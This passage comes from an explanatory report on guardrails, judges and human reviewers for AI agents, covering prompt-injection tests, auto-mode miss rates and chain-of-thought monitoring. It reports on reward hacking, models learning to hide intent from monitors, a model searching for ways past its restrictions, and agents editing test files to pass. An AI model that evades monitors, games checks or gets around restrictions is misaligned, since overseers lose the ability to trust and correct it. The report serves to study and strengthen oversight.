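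An overeager action is an attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting a project's remote branches after a vague request to clean up. The second stage removes most of the false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. If 200 calls in a run reached the judge, a false-block rate of 8.5 per cent would cause about 17 needless interruptions, while a rate of 0.4 per cent would cause fewer than one. The 17 per cent miss rate is uncertain because it is based on 52 actions, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 9 to 30 per cent.

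In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had recognised the danger but misread the user's consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Other judges have trouble with consent too. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests guardrail models on pairs of contexts, one that authorises an operation and one that doesn't. One of three models judged both contexts correctly in only 4 of 24 pairs, while the other two did so in 23 and 20. Ray ran a similar test with 123 pairs of identical tool calls, where the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from untrusted tool output. A 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 96.7 per cent of pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 56.1 per cent, and an even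 smaller one did no better than guessing.

### Tests of auto mode by others

Anthropic has since given the judge more context, such as whether a code repository is public. It hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode with synthetic cases. After Anthropic made changes, the miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The second round included attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, so the improvement doesn't come only from patching known examples. In another study, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, a miss rate of 11 per cent.

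Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test planted instructions. With auto mode on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three current Claude models. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 per cent without auto mode, so the guardrail had almost nothing to stop. The test is more informative about OpenAI's Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with Codex's auto-review, so auto-review stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a newer version of auto-review.

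*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary account on besthub.dev, reports much less favourable results from a stress test that appears to be independent of Anthropic. The test's 128 scenarios varied in how much an action could affect and how risky its setting was. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81.0 per cent) and blocked 19.8 per cent of the permitted actions. Claude Opus labelled the actions and people verified the labels.

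Fifty-one of those misses were actions that auto mode's earlier steps allowed, so they never reached the judge and a better judge wouldn't have stopped them. Of the 91 unauthorised actions that did reach it, the judge missed 64, or 70.3 per cent, which is still far worse than Anthropic's 17 per cent. The scenarios may have contained many borderline cases about consent, which are the judge's known weakness, while Anthropic's 52 actions came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. Until others repeat the stress test, it is stronger evidence that the miss rate depends heavily on the mix of actions than that auto mode usually misses most violations.

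### Ray's test of 23 judges

Ray compared 23 judges, including open models, commercial models and dedicated guardrail models, on 132 items from AgentDojo, which tests how agents handle planted instructions. The items were 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals.

Each judge gave every item a risk score. Ray used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the scores separated attacks from harmless items. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and models with more parameters weren't consistently better.

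Ray also used known violations to set each judge's threshold to meet a target miss rate. At a target of 5 per cent, every judge had to block everything. At 10 per cent, Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, missed 1.0 per cent of the attacks but blocked 78 per cent of the harmless items.

The poor result at 5 per cent reflects the small sample. Ray set each threshold using half of the items, which included only 17 or 18 attacks. The procedure needs at least 19 to certify a miss rate of 5 per cent, just as it needs 3,999 to certify 0.025 per cent. With fewer, the gate has to block everything, even if the judge is perfect. At 10 per cent, the threshold had to catch all 17 or 18 attacks, so a single attack with a low score could force the gate to block most harmless items.

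The items were also short instructions, not tool calls with their arguments and history. A judge that read "send the file to this address" without knowing who had asked for it would have little basis for deciding whether it was an attack. Ray's figures therefore probably understate how well these judges could perform inside a harness, although the AUCs show that many of them separate attacks from ordinary requests rather poorly on the wording alone.

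### Comparing the mechanisms

| Mechanism | Violations missed | Permitted actions blocked | Delay and cost | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and sandboxes | None on a route that is closed, all on one that is open | Every legitimate use of a closed route | Almost no delay, but people must maintain them | Follows from the design |
| Deterministic rules | Under 10% of unsafe code executions with AgentSpec | Varies by rule: 0 of 161 refusals were wrong for one gate, 40 of 42 for another | Microseconds to milliseconds | Developers |
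| Trained two-stage classifier | One serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts | At most about 0.05% of exchanges | About 1% more computation | Developer |
| Language-model judge (auto mode) | 5.7% to 17%, or 70.3% in the stress test | 0.4%, or 31.9% in the stress test | A short model call, and a longer one if the first answer is to block | Developer, and an apparently independent test |

These figures can't be used to rank the mechanisms, because each comes from a different task and some measure different things. The error rates for Reddy and colleagues' gates are shares of the calls the gates refused, while Anthropic's false-block rate is a share of harmless calls. The classifier also has a narrower job than auto mode's judge. It looks for dangerous weapons information, which few users request, while the judge has to work out what a particular user wanted.

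Delays are easier to compare. Running an exact rule on every call adds very little, so it makes sense to close unneeded routes first, then write rules for limits that software can compute, and leave the judge with the calls that depend on meaning. Auto mode roughly follows this order. The risk is that a call allowed by an early step skips every later check, as with the 51 unauthorised actions that never reached auto mode's judge. In a payment system, a rule should therefore be able to refuse a payment by itself, but a payment that passes the rule should still go to the judge if the user's consent is in doubt.

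Almost all the favourable results come from the people who built the guardrail, and Anthropic paid for both the Apollo and the Trajectory Labs tests. A buyer can check the false-block rate fairly easily by replaying a few thousand past tool calls without executing them and reviewing what the guardrail would have blocked. The miss rate is harder to measure because real violations are rare. Anthropic collected only 52 violations for its test, even though it could draw on all its employees' sessions.

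## What changes when the monitor can intervene?

Replaying past tool calls shows which ones a guardrail would have blocked. It can't show what the agent would have done after a block, because in the recording the call went through. During a live run, the refusal becomes new input for the model, and the agent may stop, ask for approval, repair its plan or propose another violation. A guardrail with the same error rates could therefore make one agent much safer and barely affect another.

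### Two agents with identical recordings

Ray uses two imaginary agents, each making two proposals, to prove that recordings of unguarded runs can't show what changes when the monitor can intervene. The probabilities below are examples, and the proof works for any values between 0 and 1. The judge gives every proposal the same score, so its scores don't distinguish violations from permitted actions.

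| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal is a violation | 10% | 10% |
| Second is a violation, if the first went through | 0% | 0% |
| Second is a violation, if the gate blocked the first | 0% | 50% |

The two agents produce the same recordings and judge scores without a gate, but a gate has to treat them differently. To rule out every violation, it has to block each agent's first proposal, which stops a permitted action 90 per cent of the time. It can then let agent A continue, but it has to block agent B again. On average, the gate blocks 0.9 permitted actions per run for A and 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 for B.

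A gate that blocked only the first proposal would prevent every violation by agent A but raise the share of agent B's runs with a violation from 10 to 50 per cent. The firm could not predict this increase by analysing the unguarded recordings, because they contain no blocks.

### Why a gate needs a record of its refusals

Ray's second example is less extreme because its judge can partly distinguish violations from other proposals. The judge gives 40 per cent of first proposals a high score, and 80 per cent of those are violations. The other 60 per cent get a low score, and 20 per cent of those are violations. If the gate allows the proposal, the run ends. If it blocks the proposal, the agent makes one more, which always gets a low score.

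Suppose 40 per cent of runs receive a high score, and violations occur in 80 per cent of those runs and 20 per cent of the rest. Without a gate, 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44 per cent of runs contain a violation. If a gate blocks only high scores, a replay of the recordings would leave just the low-scoring violations, which is 0.6 × 0.2 = 12 per cent of runs. But suppose the agent makes a new proposal after each block, and 60 per cent of these are violations that the gate lets through because their scores are low. They add 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 per cent, for a total of 36 per cent. The gate therefore lowers the violation rate by 8 percentage points, compared with 32 in the replay.

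After the gate blocks a low-scoring proposal, only 2 per cent of second proposals are violations. The judge scores both kinds of second proposal the same, so a gate can separate them only if it has kept the first score. To hold unsafe runs to 5 per cent, a gate that keeps the first score has to block an average of 0.55 permitted proposals per run. A gate that uses only the current score and the step number has to block 0.86, and a gate with a single fixed threshold has to block 1.14.

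Ray also gives a general rule for when blocking is worthwhile. The gate should block if

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ.

Here p is the probability that the proposal is a violation, λ is the loss from an unsafe run, and w is the loss from blocking a permitted action. Γ is the expected loss over the rest of the run after a block, minus the expected loss after an allowed action. Using a static test means assuming that Γ is zero. If refusals tend to provoke worse proposals, Γ is positive and the gate should require a higher p before blocking. In practice, operators can learn Γ only by observing how the agent reacts to refusals.

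### Ray's reruns with a real agent

Ray therefore reran an agent with a gate that dropped any proposed call its judge scored at or above a threshold. The agent was Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model running locally. The tasks came from AgentDojo and covered banking, travel, the chat program Slack and general office work. Each run included a planted instruction, and there were 949 runs in each condition.

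| | No gate | Lighter gate (7B judge) | Stricter gate (3B judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 (4.7%) | 30 (3.2%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped most attacks, but only by blocking nearly four in five calls. The lighter gate's reduction in successful attacks could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). In the 560 runs of office work, no attack succeeded even without a gate, so the stricter gate had no successful attacks to prevent. It still blocked 85 per cent of calls there, and task completion fell from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent.

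The Slack tasks show how poorly static scores can predict results in use. In Ray's test on recorded instructions, the stricter gate's judge had an AUC of 0.44 on the Slack items, slightly worse than guessing, but the gate cut successful attacks from 25 to 3 in 105 runs. Gemma-2-9B had an AUC of 0.84 on the same items, but its gate made no clear difference in the reruns at any of three thresholds. It blocked at most 3 per cent of calls, while the stricter gate blocked 60 per cent.

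Other differences besides feedback could also explain this reversal. The thresholds differed, and the recorded Slack items included only five attackers' goals and lacked the context of a tool call. A gate that blocked 60 per cent of calls at random would probably stop many attacks too. Testing one would show how much the judge contributed beyond the effect of blocking that many calls.

Ray reran the gates on 389 pairs of tasks and attacks, leaving out the office work. The stricter gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the counts were 29 and 22. Ray's explanation is that a block can redirect the agent into a different attack.

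That explanation is plausible, but some of the new attacks may be due to chance. The lighter gate blocked no calls in the travel tasks, so its runs there should have matched the unguarded ones. Instead, successful attacks rose from 8 to 9 and completed tasks fell from 15 to 13. Successful attacks without any gate also fell from 45 to 38 between the first set of runs and the paired set. Comparing two unguarded runs of each pair would show how often a new attack appears by chance, and only new attacks beyond that rate would be evidence of feedback.

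All these figures come from one single-author preprint, which used a small model that completed only a quarter of its tasks. A stronger agent might be better at recovering from refusals, or at getting around them. In either case, it makes sense to follow Ray's recommendation that anyone reporting on a guardrail state whether the agent can see the block, and publish paired reruns with task success alongside the error rates.

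### How agents respond to a refusal

Reddy and colleagues found that a refusal often helped their airline agent but didn't guarantee recovery. With GPT-4o-mini, at least one gate blocked something in 26 of the 50 tasks. The success rate on those tasks rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent, so two thirds of the guarded runs still failed. With GPT-5.2, the gates intervened in 18 tasks, and success on those rose from 33.3 to 66.7 per cent, although the agent did worse on three of them. The two models triggered the gates on different sets of tasks, so the comparison is only weak evidence that stronger models recover better.

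Reddy and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues argue that the response to a fault depends on the harness and doesn't improve when a developer upgrades the model. Zhang and colleagues' claim seems too strong, because the model still has to find a plan that the rules permit, even though the harness controls what the refusal message contains, how many attempts the agent gets and when to stop.

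Sometimes the agent should refuse a request. In one airline task, a customer gave false information to get a cancellation that the policy prohibited. The agent handled this correctly in all 16 runs with gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them. The gate checked the booking in the database, so the customer's false information did not affect its decision.

In Kekatos and colleagues' evacuation simulation, a simple program replaced the language model and usually recovered when the shield refused a call. The shield refused at least one call in 308 of the 400 episodes, and the program still delivered the patient's record lawfully in 248 of those 308. Each refusal identified the kind of rule the call had broken. If the destination was wrong, the program tried the next facility, and if an authorisation was missing, it requested one and tried again. This result is close to a best case, because the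 program always interpreted the refusal correctly and never tried to evade the rule.

### What should follow a block

An explanation helps an honest agent, but it can also help an attacker. The message "This payment needs a manager's approval" tells the agent what to do next and reveals little that an attacker could use, provided the gate also adds up split payments. "The judge found the phrase about the diagnosis suspicious" shows an attacker which phrase to change. So it makes sense to give full reasons for exact rules and vaguer ones for a judge's verdicts. Kekatos and colleagues tested whether their explanations helped an attacker replan and found no effect, but they caution that their sample was too small to rule one out.

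A retry limit matters most when the check can be wrong. If a judge misses 10 per cent of violations and its errors are independent, cutting the limit from ten attempts to three lowers an agent's chance of getting a violation through from 65 to 27 per cent. The limit rarely stops permitted actions if false blocks are also rare and independent. At a false-block rate of 5 per cent, only about one permitted action in 8,000 would fail three times in a row. Retrying doesn't help when the rule itself is faulty. In Reddy and colleagues' retail test, a bug made a gate refuse corrected retries that the tool would have accepted. After the last attempt, the harness should pass the case to a person, as Claude Code's auto mode does after three consecutive blocks.

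A refusal can also leave a task half finished. Suppose an airline agent moves a customer to another flight by booking the new seat before cancelling the old one. If the gate refuses the cancellation, the customer has paid for two seats. The harness could avoid this by checking both steps before carrying out the first, or by recording how to undo each step. The undo also has to be a permitted action, or the gate may refuse to cancel the new booking too.

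### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have a well-developed method for handling software that can't be trusted to continue. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, high-performing controller with a simple one that engineers can verify thoroughly. A small decision module monitors the system and switches to the simple controller when necessary.

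The module has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. In a machine that balances a pole upright, waiting until the pole has started to fall would be too late. Engineers therefore first work out the recovery region R, the set of angles and speeds from which the simple controller can still keep the pole up. At each check, the module leaves the complex controller in charge only if the system is certain to remain inside R until the next check. The guarantee depends only on the module and the simple controller, so it holds no matter how sophisticated or faulty the complex controller is.

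Some agents have a simple fallback. If an invoice agent misbehaves, a short program can hold all payments and queue them for the accounts department. A research agent could fall back to read-only file access. These fallbacks work because the firm can tolerate held payments or read-only access for a while.

Many tasks have no such state. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave customers unable to log in, but continuing may be no better for them. Stopping an agent that is defending a network during an attack gives the attacker the initiative. Even the invoice queue is safe only until suppliers stop delivering. In Kekatos and colleagues' simulation, the shield was right to let 60 deliveries fail, but each failure left an urgent patient's record undelivered.

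Ray's theory of enforcement avoids this difficulty by defining a block as an action with no external effect. But a firm also has obligations, which it can breach by not acting.

Another difference is that engineers can calculate R for a pole from the laws of motion, but there are no comparable equations for what a language model will propose next or how a supplier will respond to an email. Unlike the complex controller in Simplex, an agent that remains active after a refusal may also try to get around it. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour looking for a way past its restrictions.

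Preparing the fallback before it is needed is the part of Simplex that carries over best. For the database, engineers could keep the old copy running until the new one has passed its tests, so they can switch back at any step. The gate would block the agent from deleting the old copy until then. If nobody can design a fallback for part of the task, that is a good reason not to let the agent start that part unsupervised.

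### When a monitor's verdicts train the model

A refusal during a run changes the model's context but not the model itself. Reinforcement learning, a slower feedback loop, does change the model. Developers score the model's attempts at a task and adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores often come from graders, which are language models that read a transcript and rate it. If a monitor's alarms lower the score, the model can improve its score by behaving better or by making bad behaviour harder for the monitor to detect.

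These outcomes can look the same on a dashboard that shows only alarms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs involve misbehaviour and the monitor flags 90 of them. After training, it flags only 5 of another 1,000. If it still detects 90 per cent of cases, about 6 runs now involve misbehaviour. If the model has learned to conceal misbehaviour and the monitor detects only 10 per cent of cases, about 50 do.

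This matters most for the chain of thought, where models sometimes state openly that they plan to cheat. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) addresses reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. It observes that the only general remedy so far had been people watching for unintended behaviour, which is unlikely to scale. A second model can take over some of that work by monitoring the chain of thought. The blogger thezvi, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, quotes OpenAI's finding that optimising the chain of thought by penalising what the monitor finds doesn't eliminate all misbehaviour and can cause a model to hide its intent.

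OpenAI's policy is therefore to avoid letting graders score the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that the company accidentally broke this policy while training some recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the evidence that this hadn't made monitoring less useful, and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI has kept the policy and is working on better internal processes to prevent a repeat.

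Anthropic has had the same problem several times. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of the chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought near the end of its training, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have fixed its process after noticing that one. Such exposure makes a clean chain of thought weaker evidence of good behaviour, though it doesn't prove that the models learned to hide anything.

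A monitor can influence training even if its verdicts aren't used in grading. OpenAI monitors the chain of thought in its most advanced training runs, and staff may pause a run after an alert. If a developer then deleted the flagged transcripts and trained on the rest, the model would learn only from behaviour that the monitor had not flagged. The same could happen more gradually if staff kept adjusting the training until the alerts stopped. Either would probably put less pressure on the model than a direct penalty, but the developer would still be selecting for misbehaviour that the monitor misses as well as for good conduct.

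### Keeping some monitoring passive

One precaution is to keep at least one passive monitor, whose verdicts neither reach the agent nor affect its training score. The agent can't probe it by trial and error, because it gets no feedback from the monitor's alarms. If the gate's alarms fall while the passive monitor's stay level, the agent may have learned to avoid triggering the gate. The comparison works best if the two use different evidence, such as proposed tool calls for the gate and later supplier complaints for the passive monitor.

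Detecting misbehaviour is useful even if developers don't train the model to avoid setting off the monitor, because they can still fix the cause. If the monitor reveals that a model passes a programming test by editing the test file, developers can make the file read-only and correct the scoring, then use the monitor to check whether the cheating has stopped or moved elsewhere. The monitor's value as evidence declines a little each time they do this, so it is worth reserving for important decisions.

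The larger cost of keeping a monitor passive is the harm it could have prevented. Suppose an agent proposes 100 improper payments a month, each for EUR 7,200, and the gate stops 90. A passive monitor detects 8 of the other 10, but only after the money has gone. Leaving it passive costs the firm up to EUR 57,600 a month, less whatever it recovers. Connecting the monitor to the gate would stop those 8 payments, unless the agent found another route. But the firm would then lose its independent check on how many violations still get through.

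The firm could instead connect the monitor to the gate in a random 90 per cent of runs and leave it passive in the rest. The expected loss would fall to EUR 5,760 a month, but measurement would be slower, because the firm would find fewer than one missed payment a month in the passive runs and could need a year to collect ten. This split also does not protect the monitor if the firm later trains the agent on runs in which the monitor blocked something, since the agent could learn from those runs what to avoid and then avoid it in every run.

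For irreversible harms, such as a leak of patient records, it is hard to justify leaving the monitor passive in even a small share of runs. Developers can test those cases in a sandbox with invented records and let the agent finish without the monitor intervening.

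## Can a person who watches or approves serve as the controller?

With a passive monitor, a person has to make any correction. An approval gate also depends on a person's judgement. Research on how well people do this job with AI agents is recent and limited, but researchers in both road safety and medicine have compared machines that warn a person with machines that act on their own.

### Warning the driver or braking the car

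Forward collision warning alerts a driver who is about to hit the vehicle ahead. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond. *Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and Front Automatic Braking* (Cicchino, 2018) compared General Motors cars that had these options with cars of the same models that didn't. The study, done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used crash data from police reports in 23 US states.

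| | Insured vehicle years | Times the car hit one in front | Adjusted change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 319,768 | 1,897 | | |
| Warning only | 464,212 | 1,965 | 17% fewer | 4% to 28% |
| Warning and braking | 82,004 | 236 | 43% fewer | 25% to 57% |

Cars with automatic braking hit the vehicle in front about 31 per cent less often than cars with only a warning, after adjustment for the driver's age, gender, marital status and insurance risk, and the car's model, headlights and location.

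That difference isn't due to the brake alone. The warning-only cars used a camera that could detect vehicles up to 60 metres ahead and worked only above 40 km/h. The braking cars had radar with a range of about 110 metres, and their automatic braking also worked at very low speeds. Buyers also chose these options themselves, and people who pay for automatic braking may drive differently in ways the adjustment missed.

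Cicchino's *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (2017) covers several other makes. Warnings alone reduced these crashes by 27 per cent, and warnings with automatic braking reduced them by 50 per cent. Low-speed systems that braked without first warning the driver reduced them by 43 per cent, which suggests that much of the benefit doesn't depend on the driver's response. But cars with both warnings and automatic braking were hit from behind 20 per cent more often, possibly because they stopped more abruptly.

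Heavy trucks are a counterexample. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020) reports that trucks with a warning had 22 per cent fewer crashes of all kinds, while trucks with automatic braking had 12 per cent fewer. The data came from 62 carriers, whose drivers and routes may have differed. The result at least shows that a warning can be very useful to a professional who is already paying attention.

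A warning alone may well be less effective for agents than for cars. A driver is watching the road with a foot near the brake, but someone supervising an agent is often doing other work when the alert appears.

### Who adjusts the insulin?

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body, and too much or too little is dangerous. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 112 patients to a system that adjusted insulin automatically and 56 to a control group that used a pump with a glucose sensor. According to the medical news site the limbic, the control group's pumps didn't adjust the dose automatically. Those patients therefore had to read the sensor and decide for themselves.

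The main outcome was the share of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. In the closed-loop group it rose from 61 to 71 per cent, while in the control group it stayed at 59 per cent. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day. The closed-loop group also spent slightly less time below 70, so the reduction in high glucose didn't come with more low glucose.

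Random assignment removes the problem of buyers choosing their own equipment, and all 168 patients completed the trial. The patients knew which system they had, and this could have affected how they managed their diabetes. The trial was too small to compare rare emergencies. Neither group had a serious episode of low blood sugar, and one patient in the closed-loop group developed diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin. According to the review *The Artificial Pancreas and Type 1 Diabetes*, other randomised trials also favour closed-loop systems over pumps with sensors.

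The patients in the control group had a good display and strong reason to pay attention, but they also had to sleep and work, while a pump can keep making small corrections all night. The closed-loop group still relied on some human control. *Closed-loop system offers better control than pump with sensor, six-month trial finds* (2019), a summary from the American College of Physicians, calls the system a hybrid. In such systems the patient still tells the pump about meals, which a glucose sensor can detect only after the food has started to affect blood glucose.

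### Ninety-seven emails at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, the program that sent orders to the stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the incident in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

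A technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had activated an old function called Power Peg. On the eighth server, the switch still activated Power Peg, which no longer detected when it had filled an order and kept sending more orders.

Some orders arrived before the market opened at 9:30. Between 8:01 and the opening, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails about these orders. The emails named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, employees generally didn't review them on arrival, and nobody acted on them.

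Over the next 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Senior employees were watching, and Knight's risk dashboard showed them a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But the dashboard didn't display the limit, raise an alert or stop any orders, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, the employees couldn't quickly tell where this one came from.

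Engineers then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. That activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. At a steady rate, these would have passed $2 million in less than a second, so after 9:30 only an automatic limit could have stopped the fault while it was small. In the almost hour and a half that employees had before 9:30, someone who understood the emails could have fixed the server or kept the router out of the market. The SEC also concludes that a second check of the installation could have found the missed server days earlier. People could have served as the controller at both points, but Knight had no procedure for checking the installation and no real alert.

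The important emails are easy to pick out in hindsight, but if employees received dozens of similar messages on ordinary mornings, ignoring them was at least understandable. The repair is more worrying for anyone who relies on a person with a stop button, because those engineers were alert and had the power to act but didn't correctly understand the fault.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of this in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which drew mainly on industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

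Automation makes both jobs harder. Operators who rarely control the process by hand lose the skill, yet they have to take over in abnormal conditions, when they need more skill than usual. They also start with a less detailed picture of recent events than if they had been in control. And a good automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

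She also relied on earlier research into vigilance. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional jump of twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. An employee watching a dashboard for a rare violation has a similar task, but with more distractions.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task. When the aid failed to report an event that was visible on the instruments, participants responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for participants who faced the same events without an aid. Participants with an aid also followed some wrong recommendations that the instruments contradicted.

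Workload also affects how well people monitor. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993 that people doing several tasks at once were worse at noticing failures when the automation had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied. They did well when monitoring was their only task. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, mentions the effect of competing tasks as a concern. A developer who starts an agent in order to work on something else is in the situation where people monitor badly.

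A more reliable agent can still be safer even if its reviewer is less attentive. Suppose one agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 actions and an attentive reviewer catches half of them, so 10 remain. A better agent makes one error in 5,000 actions, and its bored reviewer catches none. That leaves an average of only 0.2 errors per 1,000 actions. But the firm would be wrong to assume that the bored reviewer reduces errors further.

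### Do people read what they approve?

Claude Code originally asked users to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, compared with an earlier figure of 93 per cent. Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

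A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only 3 prompts in 100 deserve a refusal, a perfect reviewer approves the other 97. To measure attention, someone has to plant violations and count how many the reviewers catch.

Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid professional testers. During a coding session in a test environment, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. They rejected the command 13.6 per cent of the time. Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same commands. The published counts are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

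| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this test, a human reviewer would have added very little as a second check. Requiring the tester's approval as well as auto mode's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers tended to miss the same commands as auto mode. They caught 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, but would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of auto mode's.

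Testers caught about 17 per cent of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but each tester received only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach the fiftieth. The early figure probably matters more, because if people miss five in six dangerous commands near the start of a session, asking them less often may not be enough.

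The test may underestimate developers who are protecting their own work, because these testers had no production database to lose and didn't know the project well. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that auto mode beats manual approval, since it was about to make auto mode the default. Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the experiment.

Its evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and their choice may depend on the task. The flagging process could also have selected different kinds of session in the two groups.

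Firms could measure their own reviewers in the same way, by occasionally inserting a fake violation that does nothing if somebody approves it. Airport security staff already use a similar system, which projects images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The fakes would give the firm a miss rate, and reviewers would see violations more often, which may help them stay vigilant.

### From approving to interrupting

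Users also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on a study Anthropic published in February 2026. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* puts the figure for experienced users at over 40 per cent.

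Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about 10 sessions, according to the text of Anthropic's study in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand (a human in the loop), while experienced users tend to let the agent proceed and step in when something goes wrong (a human on the loop).

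This seems a sensible way to supervise code edits, which are easy to reverse, but not commands that do irreversible harm before anyone can interrupt. It is unclear whether experienced users supervise better. Someone who no longer receives prompts can correct the agent only by interrupting it, and experienced users may also give it harder tasks that need more correction. An interruption might stop a dangerous command or just change the colour of a button. The study counts the interruptions that happened, so it can't show how many the agent needed.

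### What the reviewer has to go on

Inattention explains only some bad approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, including some of the same ones, the prompt didn't give the user enough information.

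One such prompt was a request for permission to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but it runs whatever is in the file, so a user can read the whole prompt and still not know what will happen. These reports cover only problems, so they can't show how often approval works well. They do show that a prompt can fail even an attentive user, because it gives the command but not its effects on the files.

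Showing people more detail doesn't always help them catch an agent's errors. Grunde-McLaughlin et al. (2026) ran three user studies with an agent that operates a computer, and participants missed small but important errors in its long record of actions. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't meaningfully improve their final accuracy. Saving time is useful when the loop has a deadline, but extra confidence without extra accuracy could make people more likely to approve mistakes.

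Long records also take time to read. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe five cooperating agents that had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need half an hour to read them, probably longer than it would take to look up the answer.

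### One fly in place of the group

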